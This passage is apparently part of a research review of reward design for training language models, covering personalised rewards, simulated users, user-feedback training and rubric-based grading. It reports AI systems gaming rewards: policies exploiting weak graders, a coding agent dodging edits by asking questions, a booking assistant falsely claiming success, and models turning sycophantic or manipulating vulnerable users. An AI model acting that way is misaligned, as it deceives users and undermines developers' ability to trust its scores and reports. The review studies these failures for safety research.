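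The paper also proves that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. But average value is not always the better goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count gives those preferences less weight than an average does.

### Distributions in place of single scores

To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a range of possible scores. One version gives a mean and a variance, and another gives a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. For the late order, an accurate model would show scores for the immediate refund split between 0 and 1, and scores for asking concentrated at 0.9. A cautious developer could then rank each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, which would put asking first.

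They tested this on a collection of response pairs, half of which annotators had judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which half a pair came from. The researchers measured the share of variation in scores that the responses themselves explained, with the rest due to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, that share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined, which revealed the mixture.

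Ranking by the bottom of the range also made the reward models safer. On prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, they scored the harmful answer above a safe one less often.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
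| The same model, ranked by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when the ranking used its average. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

Zhang and colleagues refined the method to account for how strongly each annotator preferred a response. On MultiPref, their model picked the preferred response as accurately as a standard one (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one pair of responses that annotators disagreed on and one that they agreed on, it identified the contested pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. That may be enough to flag questions for review, but not to settle individual cases. A distribution also shows only that customers differ, so the agent can't use it to work out which kind of customer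 has just written.

### Rewards fitted to a user or group

If the developer knows something about the user, the reward can take it into account. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, describes two main approaches. Some developers train several reward models, each for a different segment of the population, and others fit a reward to each user. Few users provide enough data for a separate model, so the second approach describes each person by a few numbers, such as weights on shared parts of the reward, and estimates them from a handful of choices. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) does this without recording which person gave which answer, though its tests used simulated control tasks rather than language.

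A written description of the user can serve the same purpose. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model summarise each user's past conversations with ChatGPT into a persona. Of 5,000 users, 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. The policy wrote 64 responses to each request, a reward model scored them given the persona, and training favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest.

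The researchers also trained the same starting model on the same requests without personas. They then had OpenAI's o3 compare each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones.

| Win rate against ChatGPT's original responses | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Trained without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Trained with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

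Personas helped most with fit to the user, and they did not make the model worse at following instructions. Ten people preferred the persona-trained model to the starting model in 74% of comparisons, but they did not compare it with the model trained without personas. The evidence for the benefit of personas therefore comes only from a model grader.

Such a reward is only as good as the grader's judgement of what suits a given person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer met a particular user's known criteria and the other was designed to miss them. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in at most 75.94% of cases in any subject area. It did not see the user's history in that test, so it must have relied on the overlap between what the user wanted and what people generally want. Human raters had also scored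 the answers that missed the criteria somewhat lower on general helpfulness, a difference that would have made the choice easier.

Adding the user's raw history made the graders less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into explicit criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. For the late order, the grader would get the criterion "This customer usually takes store credit" instead of two years of her messages. A personal standard can therefore be a rubric written for one person instead of one task.

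### Rewards for asking

An agent has no relevant history when a customer is new or a need has never come up before, so it has to ask. A reward can train it to do so. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) started with questions that have known answers, mostly in mathematics and medicine. A language model removed details needed to answer each question and listed them. A second model played the user, revealing a missing detail only if the agent asked for it, and also assigned the rewards.

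| Stage | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last turn | Asks, but about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Gives a correct answer | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |
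| Last turn | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Training a small Qwen model with GRPO on these rewards raised its accuracy on AskBench, the researchers' test of incomplete questions, from 33.2% to 61.5%. Among the cases it answered, the model obtained every missing detail in 21.4% before training and 67.9% after. GPT-4.1 obtained every missing detail in only 11.8% but answered 49.5% correctly, which suggests it often guessed.

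The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate set of clear tasks, the untrained model always responded directly, but the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. The figures are consistent with a sample of only eight tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the rewards give a reason to expect one. Every training request was missing something, and an early answer always lost 2 points, so nothing taught the model when to stop asking. The late-order calculation suggests including complete requests in the training and penalizing each question slightly.

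*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents with simulated users who have different preferences, and rewards the agents for completing the task, sparing the user effort and fitting those preferences. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that agents trained this way on deliberately vague requests learned to ask questions only when necessary.

AskBench shows that agents can be taught to ask for missing details when those details lead to one right answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover disagreements about values or differences between users. Asking the customer about the remedy resembles the AskBench cases, because her reply settles the question. Asking her how courteous the message should be would not help much.

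### Simulated users

An agent can only practise asking questions if someone answers, and in training a language model nearly always plays that role. The simulated user's behaviour therefore becomes part of the reward specification. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers make the work too easy. They tend to open with their full name, email address and order number, where a real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Agents succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that users who say less cause a further problem, because they withhold information that the reward depends on.

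Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same graders and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user. Another had learned from messages real people sent to chatbots. The graders saw the user's underlying goal, which the assistant had to infer from the conversation.

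In tests with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1%. In an automatic test, the differences were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and there was no clear difference in mathematics or coding. This fits the view that who the person is matters most on tasks with no single correct answer.

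### Live user reactions

Some companies avoid simulation by training on what their users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, began with a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day and is trained on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In a controlled comparison among users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

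The account also describes how Composer exploited its reward, which depended partly on the edits it made and did not penalise it for code it had not written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the rate of editing fell sharply until the company changed the reward. AskBench rewards asking clarifying questions, but Composer used them to avoid a bad score. A question is useful when its answer could change what the agent does next, and counting questions does not measure this.

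Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done. They add the condition that the reward must capture what users want. The main dispute about this approach is whether users' reactions do capture what they want.

### Pleasing users and serving them

In the late-order example, the customer can't see the shipping records. If she gives attempt A a thumbs-up, she is approving a quick refund and an explanation she has no reason to doubt. Training on her rating would reward the agent for inventing the cause of the delay.

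*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with simulated users. In one task, a booking assistant's software returned an error that users could not see. Users gave the assistant poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving the others sensible advice.

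The researchers designed the users to respond in these ways, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. It does show that a policy that adapts to each person's preferences can also adapt to their weaknesses, which is a risk specific to personal standards. An average over all users might not reveal this adaptation.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

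OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also saw cases where the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

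The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

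Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still called such data useful, and blamed the episode on giving too much weight to short-term reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also argued that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control, so part of its response to a failure of user feedback was to offer more personalisation.

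Cursor's evidence also comes from user reactions, so it can't rule out a similar failure. But a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to run the code, while a ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-up may know only that the answer was pleasant. Reactions are better evidence when people give them later, after seeing the consequences. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to help because users will judge a finished result.

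Jin and colleagues also trained a model on rewrites prompted by users' follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail. Training on all the rewrites raised the model's score in their user-based evaluation by 2.5 points. When reward models first removed low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored below the original answer, the score rose by 23.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the reward models' standard as well as the users' feedback.

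### Grounds for correcting someone

A standard that depends entirely on the person leaves no reason to tell anyone they are wrong. If the customer wrongly insists that her parcel was three weeks late, she may give the highest score to a reply that agrees with her. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that personalised models could form echo chambers around individual users.

Defenders answer that preferences and claims need different standards. The customer can decide which remedy suits her, but a claim about how late the parcel was should be checked against the shipping records. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that makes this distinction. It first classifies what the user has said, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or a matter of values, and then checks how the model responded. Agreement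 counts as sycophancy only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

The researchers, who worked at Meta, used this grader to look for the sources of sycophancy.

- **Human preferences:** People preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three collections, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.
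- **Rubrics:** Training one small model with rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training with rubrics that played them down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect.
- **User profiles:** Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

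Rubrics and human comparisons can therefore also encourage flattery, so switching to a general standard would not remove the problem. The profile result supports the critics more directly, although it comes from giving information to models that were already trained, not from training them with personal rewards. Other evidence is mixed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models and found that personal information made them more willing to challenge users when they acted as advisers, but more likely to abandon their position when they acted as social peers.

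Training can directly reward a model for correcting false claims. Zhao and colleagues also wrote questions containing confident false claims and rewarded a model for addressing them. After training, 89.4% of the model's answers came only after it had corrected every false claim, up from 18.8%. Accuracy rose less, from 44.3% to 54.8%, and the model asked unnecessary follow-up questions in 46.3% of cases.

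A reward for replies about the late order could combine the two standards by rejecting any reply that contains a false statement and scoring the rest by how well they suit the customer. It could also reject replies that break the shop's rules, since a customer might be happiest with both a refund and the credit.

This works less well for questions of value. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, distinguishes accepting a user's false facts from always taking the user's side in a moral dispute. Records can show that a fact is false, but not whether someone who has quarrelled with her sister ought to apologise. The Meta study included moral and interpersonal cases where the user's claim was invalid. In one collection of these, users voting for the answer they liked favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In another, people from five countries taking part in a study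 of diverse values favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. A developer who wants the agent to challenge users on such questions has to choose whose judgement will justify the challenge.

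## What training does to a flawed grader or an incomplete rubric

Most of the accuracy figures given so far were measured on a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change in response to the scores. If a grader wrongly credits one answer in twenty, GRPO makes answers of that kind more likely, so the grader errs more often even though it has not changed. A better grader would make fewer mistakes in applying a rubric, but it could not add criteria that the rubric leaves out. Whether it would end reward hacking or only slow it may therefore depend on whether the flaw is in the grader or the rubric.

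### Over-optimisation

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout training, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which they treated as the true one, rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

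For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true score well:

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α determines the early gain and β the later loss, and the score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. If α is 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. With a better grader, the policy can therefore move further and reach a higher score, but for any β above zero the formula still predicts a decline if training continues past the peak.

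Random grading errors would not explain the decline. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the answers with the highest scores are still better on average, though the difference in quality is smaller than the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues concluded that their graders' errors must have had some other form. Errors that favour a particular kind of answer could explain the decline, because a policy can learn to produce that kind.

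Training the grader on more comparisons brings diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%.

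### Measuring undeserved credit

A rubric might be harder to exploit than a single score, because the grader has to check each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the grader checks them badly. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

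A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of verdicts in medicine and 75.8% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts in medicine and 19.8% in science, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

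Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training grader had not credited at the previous check but now did. They defined the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training grader starts to credit the policy's replies about the late order for offering a permitted remedy (weight 5) and for giving the true cause (weight 3). If all three panel members find that the reply does not give the true cause, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. If only two find this, the credit counts as legitimate, so the measure is conservative.

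| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, almost two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member considered satisfied. That share can rise when real improvements run out, even if false ones don't become more common. A criterion whose verdict flips back and forth also counts as new credit each time it is marked satisfied again.

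In the run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's reward kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450. By both measures, the policy ended better than it started, but the second half of the run gained nothing and lost about a fifth of the earlier HealthBench improvement. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

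Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with newer policies. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the answers on the hardest HealthBench prompts. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Scores for policies with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters also peaked and then declined.

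A constant grading error, whether too strict or too generous, cannot explain these results, because the two curves would still move together. However, the replication is not fully independent, because both teams included researchers from Scale AI and used the same rubric collection and weak grader.

### How graders give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the logical mistake in each case without mentioning the subject, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below use the late order to illustrate the three kinds of mistake.

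| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for an apology and the true cause. The reply only apologises. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for an offer of both remedies. The reply says "We'll put this right." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion names the depot that received the parcel by mistake. The reply mentions courier trouble. |

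GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. This suggests that the stronger grader has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. These weaknesses remained even though the grading prompt included a clear instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing.

The most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was overlooking one of two conditions joined in the same criterion. Splitting such criteria would help the grader, but it can also give an answer credit for meeting only one condition, as in the earlier example of "Gives a cause" and "The cause is true".

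### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no outside grader. It compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

1. The researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
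2. They measure how probable the policy finds each response, token by token, with the rubric in view. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. They remove the rubric and measure how probable the policy finds the same response.
4. They subtract the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or −0.22. A gap of zero would mean that the policy already writes without the rubric what it would write with it.

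The method depends on the policy's ability to follow a rubric in its instructions. Even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the rubric and 0.25 when it was not. Responses written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they could serve as a fixed target. Learning to exploit a careless grader does not bring the responses the policy writes without the rubric any closer to that target.

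In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training grader's reward peaked at or near the last check every time, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Across medical policies of three sizes trained with GPT-4o-mini, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest.

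The signal shows only whether the policy is still learning to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but graders who did not see the rubric judged that the answers had become worse.

### Gaps in the rubric

That run had the stronger grader, whose reward had tracked the panel's closely. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its final policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They read each pair in both orders and rated five qualities and the answer as a whole from 1 to 7.

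| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. A language model sorted their 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding a fault, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

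The changes in the model's scores matched the rubric's weights. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the criteria for including content, up from 27.6%, while its score on the criteria for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can earn that credit by adding a stock sentence. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

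For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. The policy apparently made more mistakes mainly by saying more. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

Training with a stronger grader reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. As scored by GPT-5.4, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

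### A longer reply to the late order

The manager's rubric for the late order has the same imbalance, because all three of its criteria (weighted 5, 3 and 2) reward including something. Suppose the policy produces attempt D, which adds several paragraphs to attempt B and promises that the customer's next order will arrive within two days, though the shop cannot guarantee this. Attempt D meets all three criteria and scores 1.0, the same as B, so GRPO reinforces both equally.

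Even when the grader makes no errors, if every criterion rewards an inclusion, an extra sentence can earn credit but can't lose any. The policy therefore does better to add a sentence when its message might not cover a criterion.

The manager could add a fourth criterion, "Promises something the shop cannot guarantee", with a weight of −5. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that handles negative weights by awarding points for avoiding the fault:

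reward = (weights of desired features present + sizes of negative weights avoided) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs

The sum is now 5 + 3 + 2 + 5, or 15.

| Attempt | Original rubric | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A: refund with an invented cause | 0.70 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| B: true cause and a choice of remedies | 1.00 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| D: attempt B made longer, with a false promise | 1.00 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

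If the three attempts form a group, attempt D's advantage changes from +0.71 to −1.14, and training now makes D less likely. But A's score has risen because it earns 5 points for not making a promise, even though its message still contains an invented cause. If the manager had written "Makes a false statement" instead, A would score 0.47 and D 0.67. The wording of a penalty determines which dishonest reply ranks higher, and the manager can penalize only faults she has thought of.

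The arithmetic shows what a penalty could do, but the experiment did not test one, since every weight in the training rubrics was positive. Mahmoud and colleagues leave penalties and changes to the weights for later work.

### Biases added on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which flaws a grader has, so it is hard to tell when hacking began or what caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding the flaw themselves. Their system, CHERRL, uses two graders built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other adds 0.5 to the reward when it detects a single irrelevant feature. The system records the two parts of the reward separately, so the researchers can see which one is causing the total to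 rise.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, and in each run they added one of four biases to the reward, each a bonus for answers with a particular feature. They counted reward hacking as starting at the step when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because that step depends on the thresholds chosen, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

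For answers from the first 60 steps, the last column of the table gives the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
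| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed three-part layout | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Praise of its own answer | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Fixed layout | None | – |
| Instructions | Friendly closing phrases | None | – |

Hacking generally started earlier when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including its closing phrase, so the policy keeps producing the feature and receiving the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took much longer to start exploiting it. The policy never exploited two of the features, which Wang and colleagues think was because they appeared too rarely in those tasks for it to learn to use them in time. A flaw in a grader can therefore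 do no harm in a given run, though the policy might still exploit it with longer training.

The researchers also varied the size of the bonus, which helps show whether a better grader ends hacking or only delays it. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. Cutting the bonus by 70% almost doubled the number of steps before hacking started but did not prevent it.

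The damage was visible on outside tests. The table gives scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for policies trained on instructions, and on HealthBench for policies trained on medical prompts.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric grader only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
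| Bonus for fixed layout | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for friendly closings | – | 43.2 |

All three policies that hacked the instruction task ended up worse than the untrained model. In medicine, two of the three still improved, but by much less than the policy trained without a bonus.

The problem did not show up on Arena-Hard, which uses a model grader. The self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5 there, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard grader shares some of the preferences that the hacked policies had learned to satisfy.

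A bonus of 0.5 for one easily recognised feature is cruder than most real biases, so the step numbers are weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary run would go wrong.

### Model graders as the reference

Nearly all these studies are open to the objection that they use one model to show that another is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and a similar number by science experts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight and reaches 100 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker grader.

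But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. When it disagrees with the panel, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. The steady exploitation rate of 15% to 21% in medicine may therefore partly reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good graders, which makes it weak evidence that a strong grader is still being exploited. The rise from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way. The experts had also judged answers by older GPT-4 models, and a policy trained to score well with a grader may make kinds of mistakes that those answers did not contain.

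If the reference grader shared the training grader's mistakes, hacking would usually look smaller than it is, because both would credit the same bad answers. This can happen even when the reference grader is stronger. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained with reasoning graders earned high marks from a stronger reference grader by deceiving it.

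Mathematics avoids the objection because a program can check the final answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems with graders that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table covers a policy with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of unseen problems at the start. Wang set each grader's acceptance threshold so that the grader initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

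| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |

Within the Qwen family, a larger grader slowed the hacking and limited how far it went. The largest still accepted nearly half of the policy's wrong answers by the later steps, about three times the share it accepted at the start. A 7-billion-parameter grader accepted one solution that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

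Training with even the best grader did not detectably improve accuracy. Rewarding correct answers directly did not detectably improve this policy's accuracy either, so the grader may not be the cause. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points when rewarded directly for correct answers but showed no clear gain with any grader.

The OLMo and Llama graders show that size alone does not protect a grader from exploitation. Accuracy on ordinary answers does not protect it either. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, policies exploited the more accurate of two related graders in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate grader in only one run.

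### The tastes of graders without a rubric

The finding about gaps in the rubric depends on graders that compared answers without a rubric but still had instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness separately and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so an answer with three or four false claims scored a 3 no matter how many true claims it made. An answer nearly three times as long would lose marks on this scale even if the same share of its claims were false. The instructions therefore account for some of the preference for the untrained model.

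The drop in relevance, from 5.91 to 4.82, is harder to dismiss, but it could also reflect length. A patient who wants a short reply might agree with these graders, while a doctor checking that nothing is missing might prefer the longer reply.

The disagreement was much milder on HealthBench prompts, where graders without a rubric rated the trained model 4.41 overall and the untrained one 4.64. One possible reason is that the policy's answers grew less on these prompts, to about 1.7 times their original length. The paper instead connects the milder decline with HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. Those rubrics can't be the cause, because the policy was the same one, trained on the original, less balanced rubrics, and these graders saw no rubric.

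### Single runs and small policies

Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run for each combination of grader and field, and chance can affect results a great deal. In four otherwise identical runs by Wang with a 7-billion-parameter grader, hacking reached the same advanced stage at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs and had not reached it by step 150 in the fourth. A single run could therefore give a misleading estimate of when the decline starts. Chance is less likely to have produced the decline itself, which appeared in both fields and again in the runs by Yang and colleagues.

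The policies had between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Within that range, size made little difference to hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues also found that a policy five times as large reached its peak at almost the same distance from its starting point. We can't tell from these experiments whether a much more capable policy might find flaws sooner or find it easier to earn the reward without exploiting them.

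### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would vary the grader and the rubric separately. A developer could train the same starting policy with a weak, a medium and a strong grader, pairing each grader with both the usual rubric and a version that also penalizes false statements, padding and irrelevance. Each combination would need several runs that continue well after the scores stop improving, because a short run could end before a decline begins.

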